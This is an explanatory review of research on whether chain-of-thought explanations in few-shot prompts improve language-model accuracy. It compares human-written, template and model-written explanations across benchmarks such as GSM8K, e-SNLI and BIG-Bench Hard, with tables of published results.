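# Do chain-of-thought explanations in prompts improve answers, and how do human-written explanations compare with template ones?

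## What counts as an explanation in a prompt

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a language model, a program that continues text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Along with the user's question, the prompt can include a few similar questions with answers and an explanation of why each answer is right. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether these explanations make the model's own answers more accurate, and whether it matters if they come from a person, a fill-in template or another model. They disagree partly because they use terms loosely, so studies with similar headlines have often compared different things.

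Solved examples in a prompt are called exemplars, and prompting with a few of them is called few-shot prompting. A translation prompt might list three English words with their French equivalents, then end with a fourth English word for the model to translate by continuing the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) set out the usual definitions and presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Few-shot prompting doesn't change the weights, so the exemplars affect the model only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning does change the weights and typically needs thousands of labelled examples. Zero-shot prompting uses no exemplars, only an instruction or the bare question.

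Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 exemplars, as many as its input limit would hold. Studies of explanations often use six or eight. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still describes prompting with exemplars as supplying a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns the task from that pattern or only recognises a task already present in its training data.

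A plain exemplar consists of a question and its answer, and an explained exemplar adds an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote the explained exemplar as a triple of input, chain of thought and output. Later papers use the same structure but call the middle part a "rationale" or "natural language explanation". A chain of thought is an explanation that comes before the answer and consists of the steps leading to it. Wei and colleagues chose the new name partly because explanations in earlier work had typically come after the answer.

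### Before or after the answer

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested the same explanations before and after the answer. One of their exemplars is a puzzle about who spends time with whom, with the question "Who hangs out with a student?" In the plain version, the reply is just "Mary". The explain-then-answer reply begins "Because Danielle is a student" and ends with Mary. The answer-then-explain reply begins "Mary, because" and then gives the same facts.

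The model tends to copy whichever order the exemplars show, and the order decides what its own explanation can do. A language model picks each word on the basis of the words already there. Write P for the exemplars, q for the new question, e for the explanation that the model produces and a for its answer. The probability of the whole output then splits up in one of two ways:

- explain-then-answer: p(e | P, q) × p(a | P, q, e)
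- answer-then-explain: p(a | P, q) × p(e | P, q, a)

The answer depends on e in the first line but not in the second, where the term that determines the answer does not contain e. An explanation written after the answer therefore cannot change it. The explanations inside the exemplars can change the answer in either order, as Ye and Durrett point out, because they are part of P, which appears in every term. Their argument assumes greedy decoding, in which the program takes the most probable next word each time and never goes back. If a program generated several complete outputs and kept the most probable one, a late explanation could affect which answer it chose.

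Published prompts do not always keep the explanation and the answer in a consistent order. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared explanations from several sources. When the model under test had written the explanations, the exemplars put the explanation first, but the instruction above them asked for the answer first. In one such prompt printed in the paper, Llama-3.3-70B followed the instruction and answered before explaining. When an outside model had written the explanations, the instruction asked for the explanation first. Order may therefore account for some of the difference in results between these two sources.

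### One problem, five ways

The table shows what could follow this question in a prompt: "A baker has 3 trays with 6 rolls on each and sells 5 rolls. How many rolls are left?" Both the question and the wording in the table are invented. The template comes from Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), who filled it automatically in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*. They used a much smaller model to score how strongly each word of the question pushed it towards the correct answer, then put the five highest-scoring words into the template. The example here uses four.

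| Version | Text after the question |
|---|---|
| Plain exemplar | The answer is 13. |
| Human-written chain of thought | 3 trays of 6 is 18 rolls. 5 are gone, so 18 − 5 = 13. The answer is 13. |
| Template explanation | The key words: trays, each, sells and left are important clues to predict 13 as the correct answer. The answer is 13. |
| Model-written explanation | To find the number of rolls left, first multiply the trays by the rolls on each tray: 3 × 6 = 18. Then subtract the rolls sold: 18 − 5 = 13. The answer is 13. |
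| Step-by-step instruction | The baker's problem drops out. The prompt holds only the new question, followed by "Let's think step by step." |

The last row is the method from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which uses two prompts. The first gets the model to write out its reasoning. The second repeats that reasoning and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a short reply that a program can score.

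The template row looks odd because it names 13 without showing how to reach it. Arithmetic is the worst case for this template. Krishna and colleagues illustrate it with a film review, where pointing to the key words, "great" and "amazing", is most of what an explanation could do. The human and model rows contain the same sums and differ only in style, so a reader could not reliably tell from the text who wrote which. What the writer knew also matters. Dhaini and colleagues gave the outside models the correct answer and asked them to explain it. They also gave the model under test the correct answer and had it rewrite its explanations, because the exemplars came from questions it had got wrong.

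### The test sets, and where the categories blur

A few collections of questions recur throughout this research.

- GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems with written-out solutions, each needing two to eight steps; Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- e-SNLI, from Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, adds human explanations to a large collection for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another.
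- ECQA consists of multiple-choice commonsense questions with human explanations of the answers.
- BIG-Bench Hard gathers difficult tasks from a larger collection called BIG-bench. In its Snarks task the model has to pick the sarcastic one of two nearly identical sentences, and in Causal Judgment it reads a short story and has to say how a typical person would answer a question about what caused what.

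In practice, templates and free-text explanations are hard to separate. Camburu and colleagues paid people to explain e-SNLI pairs in their own words, but some used a template such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". A search for such templates flagged 11% of the explanations, and the researchers had those redone. Wei and colleagues wrote their chains of thought by hand, but the one for a coin-flipping puzzle would fit another such puzzle if the names and number were changed. It consists of who flipped the coin, how many flips there were, the fact that this number is odd, and the conclusion.

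Automatically generated explanations can also contain all of the reasoning. In Ye and Durrett's synthetic puzzles, a program built each story from templates, and the explanation is the two sentences of the story that settle the answer. Krishna and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 departed from their template. When shown lists of single key words, it wrote explanations that picked out whole phrases, such as "never supposed". They also tailored the template to Causal Judgment by mentioning what "a typical person" would respond, and GPT-3's score rose from 60.5% to 63.1%. The Causal Judgment scores in their paper are all consistent with a test of 38 questions. If that was the test's size, the gain is one more correct answer.

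An explanation's authorship is separate from whether it contains reasoning steps. A trial that compares a human-written chain of thought with a keyword template changes both at once, so if the human text does better, the result does not show which of the two mattered.

A text labelled an "explanation" also may not explain the answer. Dhaini and colleagues give an e-SNLI example in which the first sentence describes a man dressed for cooler weather blowing leaves, and the second is "A man for cooler weather." The official label is "neutral", but the human-written explanation is that the two descriptions mean the same thing, which would support "follows from". GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini were given the label and asked to explain it, and their explanations give no reason for "neutral" either.

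### Three comparisons

The question "do explanations help?" can refer to any of these:

- (A) explained exemplars against plain exemplars;
- (B) explained exemplars against a step-by-step instruction alone;
- (C) reasoning before the answer against answering directly.

A is the most natural comparison for this question, but with explain-then-answer exemplars it changes two things at once. The prompt contains explanations, and the model reasons before it answers. In B, the model reasons in both conditions, so the comparison measures what the exemplars add to that reasoning. C concerns the model's output and needs no exemplars.

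Suppose a model gets 50% of its questions right when it answers directly with no exemplars, 60% with plain exemplars, 70% with explained exemplars and 75% with the step-by-step instruction alone. Explained exemplars then score 10 points higher than plain exemplars (comparison A) and 5 points lower than the instruction alone (comparison B). A team that ran only A could recommend writing explanations while a team that ran only B recommended against it, even though both had measured correctly. The next table lists these invented figures alongside two real sets of results on GSM8K.

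| Accuracy on GSM8K, % | Invented | Kojima and colleagues | Dhaini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no exemplars | 50 | 10.4 | 24.6 |
| Plain exemplars | 60 | 15.6 | 72.4 |
| Explained exemplars | 70 | 48.7 | 76.8 |
| Step-by-step instruction alone | 75 | 40.7 | 80.9 |
| A | +10 | +33.1 | +4.4 |
| B | −5 | +8.0 | −4.1 |
| C, without exemplars | +25 | +30.3 | +56.3 |

A equals B plus C, minus whatever plain exemplars add to a direct answer. Kojima and colleagues (2022) tested the OpenAI model text-davinci-002 with the human-written exemplars of Wei and colleagues, and their results give 8.0 + 30.3 − 5.2 = 33.1 points. Most of the large gain on A could be achieved with one sentence of instruction and no exemplars. The remaining 8 points have not held up well. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), Cheng, Pan and colleagues ran comparison B on newer models such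 as the Qwen2.5 series and found that explained exemplars generally added nothing to the instruction. All of their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so they did not directly test A.

The last column averages four models (GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B), using explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. Like the invented case, it shows a gain on A and a loss on B. Six plain exemplars raised accuracy by 48 points, which seems strange because eight raised it by only 5 in 2022. Perhaps the newer models wrote out some working even when the exemplars showed none. If so, the 4.4-point gain on A doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. The same problem normally arises with reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, without being asked. Plain exemplars don't stop them from reasoning, so A measures only what the text of the explanations contributes.

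Answer-then-explain exemplars allow a similar separation on older models. The model answers before it explains, so any gain over exemplars without explanations has to come from the explanations in the prompt.

Answer format can also distort comparisons B and C, because a prompt without exemplars does not show the model how to set out its answer. Kojima and colleagues tried two closing phrases on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps. Direct answers scored 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with the other, while answers after step-by-step reasoning scored 54.8% and 52.3%. The result for comparison C was therefore plus 42 points or minus 2, depending on the closing phrase. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% most likely reflects replies that the scoring program could not read. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem in comparison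 B. Common scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer, so it marked down correct answers that models had put in a box as instructed.

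## Trials with and without explanations

The claim that explanations in a prompt improve answers goes back to a handful of experiments from 2022. Wei and colleagues at Google ran the most influential ones, on five families of language model. They wrote eight mathematics exemplars by hand and prompted every model with them, both with and without chains of thought. They used the same eight for GSM8K and three other sets of word problems, and four separate exemplars for a fifth, multiple-choice set. They did not tune the wording of the eight to improve scores, and all the models used greedy decoding.

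### Gains by model size

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved. GPT-3 and Codex are OpenAI models, and the others come from Google. The researchers presumed the sizes of the GPT-3 models.

| Model | Weights | Plain exemplars | Explained exemplars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
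| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
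| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | not known | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

Cobbe and colleagues had set the previous best score, 55%, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on problems of this kind and training a second model to check its answers. PaLM 540B beat that score with eight examples in the prompt and no additional training.

Every model with fewer than 10 billion weights did slightly worse with explanations. Wei and colleagues read the small models' output and found fluent but illogical chains, many of which never reached an answer that a program could score. They concluded that the benefit appears only at around 100 billion weights. In their own results, however, PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion weights while LaMDA gained 2.5 at 68 billion, so size was not the only thing that mattered. A 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues also contradicts the threshold. LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, with about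 7 billion weights each, solved more problems with explained exemplars than with a step-by-step instruction alone, although stronger recent models did not.

Wei and colleagues sorted 45 wrong answers from PaLM 62B to see which kinds of errors a larger model corrected. PaLM 62B had misunderstood the question in 20 cases and left out one step in 18. PaLM 540B got a substantial share of both kinds right. Arithmetic errors were a smaller problem. When the researchers had a separate program redo the arithmetic in PaLM 540B's chains of thought, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

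Explanations helped most on problems with several steps. On a set of one-step problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without them, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. On the multi-step problems in MultiArith, GPT-3 rose from 33.8% to 91.7%. Results outside mathematics varied. PaLM 540B improved from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, but only from 78.1% to 79.9% on the commonsense questions of CommonsenseQA, where GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. PaLM 540B also rose from 7.6% to about 99% at joining the last letters of two-word names, and it got 63% of four-word names right even though the exemplars contained only two-word names. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) later found a similar pattern, with large gains in mathematics and symbol manipulation and small ones elsewhere.

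### Three controls

When exemplars include explanations, the model writes more before answering, writes down an equation, and has worked explanations in its prompt. Any of these might account for the gain, so Wei and colleagues tested three altered prompts, each keeping only one of these features. The figures below are for LaMDA 137B. SVAMP and MAWPS are sets of mostly short word problems, and the coin task is the flipping puzzle described earlier.

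| Accuracy, % | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exemplars | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then chain of thought | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

If explanations worked simply by getting the model to write down the right sum, an equation would do as well. On GSM8K it did not help at all. On SVAMP it gave 5.6 of the 7.2 points that the full chain gave, and on MAWPS about half, so for short problems much of the benefit did not need words. Wei and colleagues think that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one go. In one of them, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table-tennis session and 25% more points in the next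 20. LaMDA, prompted with equations, wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. With chains of thought, it first worked out that the second half brought 5 points and then added them up to get 9. (Oddly, the faulty equation also comes to 9, so LaMDA got its own sum wrong as well.)

The dots test whether extra computation alone improves answers. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it does more when the output is longer. In this version, the exemplars had a row of dots before the answer, one for each character of the equation that the problem needed. Accuracy was the same as with plain exemplars, so this amount of extra computation does not explain LaMDA's gain. But a chain of thought is usually several times longer than its equation, so the dots allowed less extra computation than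 a chain of thought would. Results for later models are mixed. *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler text did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. But in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a DeepSeek model improved from 54% to about 72% on an addition task when 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters were placed between the question and the answer.

LaMDA had to write out its reasoning before answering to benefit from the explanations in the prompt. When the exemplars gave the answer first and the explanation after it, LaMDA did about as well as with plain exemplars on the word problems and coin flips, and got none of the last-letter questions right. PaLM 540B showed the same pattern on GSM8K. If explanations only helped the model draw on things it learned in training, they should have helped just as much after the answer, because the exemplars contain the same text.

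### Explanations by different people

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on who wrote the chains of thought. One co-author, "Annotator A", wrote the original set. Two others, B and C, independently wrote chains for the same exemplars, told only to write the steps that led to the answer. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B scored 14.3% with A's chains, 15.5% with B's and 17.6% with C's, against 6.5% with exemplars without chains. A also wrote a terser set, which scored 11.1%.

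The differences were much larger on coin flips, where A's chains gave 99.6%, B's 77.5% and C's 71.4%. C's chains gave the highest score of the three on all four arithmetic sets, but the lowest on four of the five other tasks. Wei and colleagues report that two co-authors could not write a chain that worked for reversing a list of five items, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

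The researchers then tried chains from people with no background in machine learning. They drew three random sets of eight exemplars from the GSM8K training problems, with solutions written by paid crowd workers. Prompts with these exemplars scored between 12.6% and 12.7% on GSM8K, a little below the co-authors' chains. The comparison is inexact because both the questions and the writers changed, and the researchers used only solutions of at most two steps. It does show that the gain didn't depend on an expert writing the prompt.

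### The step-by-step instruction and its wordings

Wei and colleagues gave every model exemplars, so their trials could not show how well the models would reason without them. Kojima and colleagues tested this a few months later. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% when it answered directly, 33.8% with eight exemplars without explanations, 78.7% with the instruction "Let's think step by step" and 93.0% with eight explained exemplars. As on GSM8K, the instruction alone gave most of the gain. On GSM8K, two explained exemplars did about as well (41.3%) as the instruction (40.7%). Combining the instruction with all eight explained exemplars raised the GSM8K score from 48.7% to 51.5% but did not change the MultiArith score.

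The phrase did not help with commonsense questions. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model sometimes chose several options. When asked what would be necessary for getting in shape, it chose three of the five options, but the scoring allowed only one.

Does the wording matter? Kojima and colleagues put 16 different sentences in the same place and ran each on MultiArith:

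- Nine that invited reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. "Let's think step by step" came top and the single word "First," was close behind at 77.3%. "Let's think" on its own managed 57.5%, and "The answer is after the proof" came last.
- Four misleading ones scored between 9.3% and 18.8%. "Don't think. Just feel." was the best of them and "By using the fact that the earth is round" the worst.
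- Three irrelevant ones, such as "Abrakadabra!", scored between 13.1% and 17.5%.

Direct answers scored 17.7%, so an extra sentence helped only if it led the model to reason. One of the misleading sentences told the model to think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. It scored 18.7%, which may only mean that the model followed that instruction. The variation among the sensible wordings also matters for comparison B. On MultiArith, explained exemplars scored 14 points higher than the best phrase and 47 points higher than the proof sentence. The result of a trial that compares exemplars with a single instruction therefore depends a good deal on which instruction the researchers picked.

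Exemplars also had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues tested a model on MultiArith problems using explained exemplars from CommonsenseQA, it scored 27.0%, far below its score with the instruction. It did better with the same exemplars on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, scoring 31.9%, compared with 22.4% when answering directly, 33.5% with the instruction and 39.0% with exemplars about mathematics. Because AQuA and CommonsenseQA are both multiple-choice, the researchers took this result as a sign that models use exemplars largely to pick up the answer format.

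### Questions about a text

Ye and Durrett doubted that the gains in mathematics would carry over to reading. They tested four models on three datasets, with 250 test questions in each:

- Synthetic puzzles like the one about Mary and Danielle, with 16 exemplars in the prompt.
- Adversarial HotpotQA, with six exemplars. Each question requires the model to combine facts from two paragraphs, and the dataset adds misleading paragraphs that look similar. The researchers picked the questions so that a prompted model had got half of them right in a trial run, which is why scores start near 50%.
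- e-SNLI, with 32 exemplars.

Their main model was InstructGPT (text-davinci-001), a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Explain-then-answer exemplars raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 58.5% on the puzzles and from 53.2% to 58.2% on HotpotQA. They lowered it from 56.8% to 41.8% on e-SNLI, where guessing among the three labels would get about a third right. Answer-then-explain exemplars raised accuracy slightly on e-SNLI, to 59.4%, but lowered it to 53.6% on the puzzles and 51.5% on HotpotQA.

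OPT, a model from Meta, and the original GPT-3 had no instruction training. Explain-then-answer prompts raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 3 points for OPT and 5 for GPT-3, but lowered it for both models on the puzzles and e-SNLI. The largest drop was OPT's on the puzzles, from 40.5% to 29.6%. When the answer came before the explanation, OPT did about as well as with plain exemplars on the puzzles and e-SNLI, and 6 points worse on HotpotQA. GPT-3 gained 2 points on the puzzles and 5 on e-SNLI, and stayed about the same on HotpotQA.

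Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three datasets. With explain-then-answer, its scores rose from 72.0% to 86.9% on the puzzles, from 77.7% to 82.4% on HotpotQA and from 69.1% to 75.6% on e-SNLI. OpenAI had not said how this model differed from its predecessor, and Ye and Durrett declined to draw scientific conclusions from its results. They pointed to the tasks to explain why the other models gained so little when explanations had helped so much in mathematics. Adding numbers or tracing a program follows fixed steps, whereas the questions in these datasets depended on reading a passage correctly.

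With answer-then-explain, text-davinci-002 reached 81.1% on the puzzles, so the explanations in the prompt alone added 9 points. LaMDA showed no similar gain on mathematics. A likely reason is that a model can learn from a puzzle explanation where in the story to look, without first writing out its reasoning. The sums in an explained mathematics example don't help with the next problem.

These three datasets don't isolate the effect of who wrote the explanations, because the task, the number of exemplars and the kind of answer also differed. A program assembled the puzzle explanations by rule, Ye and Durrett wrote the HotpotQA explanations themselves, and crowd workers wrote the ones for e-SNLI. When the explanation came before the answer, InstructGPT did better with the rule-built and researcher-written explanations and worse with the crowd-written ones. The same e-SNLI explanations helped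 a little when they came after the answer, which is evidence against blaming the crowd workers.

### False explanations and wrong answers

Ye and Durrett also examined the models' explanations. They called an explanation factual if it agreed with the passage, and consistent if it supported the model's answer. One HotpotQA question was how many chapters an author's most famous manga has. InstructGPT identified the right manga but gave its chapter count as 64, which is the passage's figure for a different title. The explanation was consistent but not factual, and the answer was wrong.

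The explanation and the answer were usually either both correct or both wrong. In the puzzles, where a program could check each explanation against the story, this match held in 89.6% of cases when InstructGPT answered first. For text-davinci-002, the figure was 95.8%. On HotpotQA, where the researchers judged InstructGPT's explanations by hand, it was about 80%, whether the answer or the explanation came first.

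The match on the puzzles was near-perfect when InstructGPT answered first because its explanation supported its answer 95% of the time. Each puzzle's story determines the right answer, so an explanation that supports a wrong answer must get a fact wrong. In these cases the false explanation results from the wrong answer and can't be its cause. When InstructGPT explained first, the match dropped to 66.5%, because the model often gave a true explanation and then an answer that did not follow from it.

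A false explanation is useful because it suggests that the answer may be wrong too. Ye and Durrett used a program to check InstructGPT's five most probable answers to each puzzle and reject any whose explanation contradicted the story. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%, far more than explanations in the prompt had ever added for this model. This method works only where a program can check the facts. On HotpotQA and e-SNLI, the researchers could only count how many words the explanation shared with the passage, and the improvement was smaller.

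Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA to correct answers on GSM8K mathematics problems, and found that at most two had got there by luck rather than sound reasoning. Of 50 chains that led to wrong answers, 46% were almost correct, with one small slip or missing step. The researchers expected more lucky answers on multiple-choice and yes-no questions, where a model can easily reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

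### Where human-written explanations lowered accuracy

Google researchers soon found more tasks on which explanations did harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, ran comparison A on a wide range of language tasks, using identical exemplars with and without human-written explanations. They also tried a remedy called self-consistency. Instead of one greedy output, the model produces 40 outputs with some randomness, each with its own explanation, and the most common answer wins. These are some of their results for PaLM 540B:

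| Accuracy, % | Plain exemplars | Explained, one output | Explained, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) | 89.7 | 85.4 | 90.6 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE (inference) | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| MNLI (inference) | 82.7 | 72.0 | 79.5 |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | 67.6 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 94.6 | 87.8 | 91.1 |
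| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 84.1 | 75.6 | 78.9 |

With a single output, explanations lowered accuracy on every task in the table except GSM8K. They helped on some tasks outside the table, including open questions that the model had to answer from memory. Most of the tasks that suffered need one judgement and no steps, and there is little to explain about them. For example, the human-written explanation for a review that "contains no wit, only labored gags" is that "contains no wit" is clearly negative, which adds little to the label.

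With voting, prompts with explanations did better than plain exemplars on BoolQ, e-SNLI and RTE. On MNLI, SST-2 and QQP, voting recovered only part of the loss from adding explanations, and plain exemplars still did better. Wang and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that questions from these last three datasets were common in the model's training data, so it could answer from memory and having to explain made its answers worse.

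The notation from the previous section shows why a vote helps. Greedy decoding writes out one explanation e and takes the answer that follows from it, so one bad explanation can spoil the answer. Over many outputs, the share of votes for an answer a approaches

Σₑ p(e | P, q) × p(a | P, q, e),

which is the probability of a averaged over all the explanations that the model might have written. An answer that many lines of reasoning lead to will beat one that depends on a single odd explanation.

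For short answers, the comparison is fairer than it looks, even though plain exemplars got one attempt and explained exemplars got 40. If the model writes only a label, the most common label among 40 outputs will usually be the most probable one, and greedy decoding finds that in a single attempt. The main drawback is the extra computation needed to write 40 explanations for every question.

On WiC, voting alone left PaLM just below its score with plain exemplars and barely helped Codex, whose score had fallen from 65.5% to 55.5% when explanations were added. Replacing all the human-written explanations in the prompt with varied ones written by the model itself, and then voting, raised PaLM to 70.8% and Codex to 67.6%. Wang and colleagues noticed that models imitate the style of the explanations in the prompt. If every explanation has the form "The first … the second …", most outputs will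 too. The WiC example they print has this form, so perhaps the 40 outputs were too alike for a vote to correct much.

### What these trials can isolate

Removing the explanations from a prompt while keeping its questions and answers is a well-controlled test. If the score changes, the explanations caused it, either directly or through the reasoning they led the model to write. A gain of 39 points on GSM8K is convincing without a statistical test, but smaller effects are less certain. On e-SNLI, text-davinci-002 gained 6.5 points, but this figure comes from three random draws of exemplars, and the model's scores with explanations had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across them.

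Accuracy depends on the choice of explanations as well as the choice of exemplars. Wang and colleagues took prompts of four to six exemplars and replaced one human-written explanation with a model-written one, leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy varied substantially between swaps and was often higher than with the original human text. If explanations hurt accuracy on SST-2 or WiC in a trial, that result applies only to the set of explanations tested, and a better set might have helped.

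These trials also can't show that a person had to write the explanations. Co-authors or crowd workers wrote all the chains of thought that Wei and colleagues used, so there was no template or model-written text to compare them with. The equation prompt was the closest thing to a template, and on short problems it did nearly as well as full sentences. To test whether the source of the explanations matters, researchers have to keep the questions, the answers and their order fixed and change only the text of the explanations.

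## Trials of human-written against template explanations

The main trial of template explanations against human-written ones tested AMPLIFY, a 2023 method designed by Krishna and colleagues. They reported that template explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 far more than human-written chains of thought did. However, the two kinds of prompt also contained different examples, and most of the advantage depended on the choice of examples.

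### How AMPLIFY builds a prompt

To fill the template, Krishna and colleagues needed to know which words in a question matter most to a model's answer. Measuring this requires access to the model's internal numbers, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. That is why they scored the words with a smaller open model, or proxy, usually GPT-2 with about 125 million weights. The method has four steps:

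1. Fine-tune the proxy on the task.
2. Give the large model a set of questions with known answers, separate from the test, and keep the ones it gets wrong. Rank these by a "misclassification confidence score" and use the highest-ranked as exemplars.
3. Score the words of each exemplar with the proxy and take the top five.
4. Fill in the template and place the resulting sentence between the question and the answer.

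The score in step 2 is the proxy's probability for the wrong label minus its probability for the correct one:

score = p(wrong label) − p(correct label)

It is close to 1 when the proxy is confidently wrong and negative when the proxy prefers the correct label.

Step 3 scores each token's importance using gradient times input. A language model represents each piece of text, or token, as a list of numbers. The gradient for each number is how quickly the proxy's output for the correct label changes as that number changes. Each number is multiplied by its gradient, and the sum of the results is the token's score. A word made up of several tokens gets the average of their scores.

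In an invented example in the style of Snarks, the sarcasm task, option A is "He came three hours late, what a punctual man" and option B is "He came three minutes early, what a punctual man". A is sarcastic, but the large model picks B. The proxy gives B a probability of 0.81 and A 0.19, so the question scores 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. A question with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.10 and rank lower.

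Suppose the proxy represented each token with two numbers (GPT-2 uses 768). If "late" is (0.5, −1.0) and its gradient is (0.6, −0.2), its importance is 0.5 × 0.6 + (−1.0) × (−0.2) = 0.50. If "punctual" consists of two tokens with importances of 0.44 and 0.16, its importance is their average, 0.30. If the other three keywords are "hours", "three" and "came", the explanation is "The key words: late, punctual, hours, three and came are important clues to predict (A) as the correct answer." The model still has to infer why lateness makes the remark sarcastic.

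### Results on seven tasks

Krishna and colleagues compared AMPLIFY with plain exemplars and with human-written chains of thought, both taken from earlier work. Five of their tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard: Snarks, Causal Judgment, Ruin Names (picking the funny alteration of an artist's or film's name), Formal Fallacies (telling valid arguments from invalid ones) and Translation Errors (identifying which of six kinds of error a translation contains).

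| Accuracy, % | GPT-3, plain | GPT-3, human | GPT-3, template | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, human | GPT-3.5, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks | 52.7 | 61.1 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 |
| Causal Judgment | 55.2 | 55.2 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 76.3 |
| Ruin Names | 64.0 | 62.9 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| Formal Fallacies | 53.6 | 50.8 | 60.1 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Translation Errors | 48.2 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 60.8 |
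| CommonsenseQA | 69.3 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| Coin flips | 54.7 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 |
| Average, as published | 56.8 | 58.0 | 67.2 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 72.7 |

The published average of 58.0 for GPT-3 with human-written explanations appears to be a mistake, since the seven scores average 59.4. Even with that correction, the template prompts scored about 8 points higher than the human-written ones on GPT-3 and 10 points higher on GPT-3.5.

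The order reversed on GSM8K, where human-written chains of thought scored 43.5%, templates 27.4% and plain exemplars 22.7%. Krishna and colleagues had expected this, and they recommend AMPLIFY for tasks that depend on understanding language, not as a general replacement for chains of thought. Templates beat human-written chains by 0.5 to 4 points on three more tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

Some of the tests were very small. The Snarks scores are all consistent with a test of 36 questions, and Causal Judgment appears to have had 38, about a fifth of the 187 that *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports for the full set. One question would then change either score by almost 3 points. GPT-3's 5-point advantage for templates over human-written chains on Causal Judgment would be just two questions, 23 correct against 21. GPT-3.5's result on Snarks, 33 correct against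 25, is harder to attribute to luck. The averages also count every task equally, so the 36 Snarks questions produced 4 of the 10.4 points that GPT-3 gained over plain exemplars.

### Which exemplars the prompts contained

AMPLIFY's exemplars came from questions the large model had got wrong. The plain and human-written prompts used fixed exemplars that earlier researchers had picked without looking at this model's mistakes. Krishna and colleagues also tried the template with exemplars chosen in other ways, and those results show how much the choice mattered.

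| Average over seven tasks, % | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exemplars from earlier work | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Human-written chains from earlier work (GPT-3 average corrected) | 59.4 | 62.9 |
| Template, random exemplars | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| Template, exemplars whose key words most affect the model's output | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Template, exemplars with the lowest misclassification scores | 65.4 | 69.8 |
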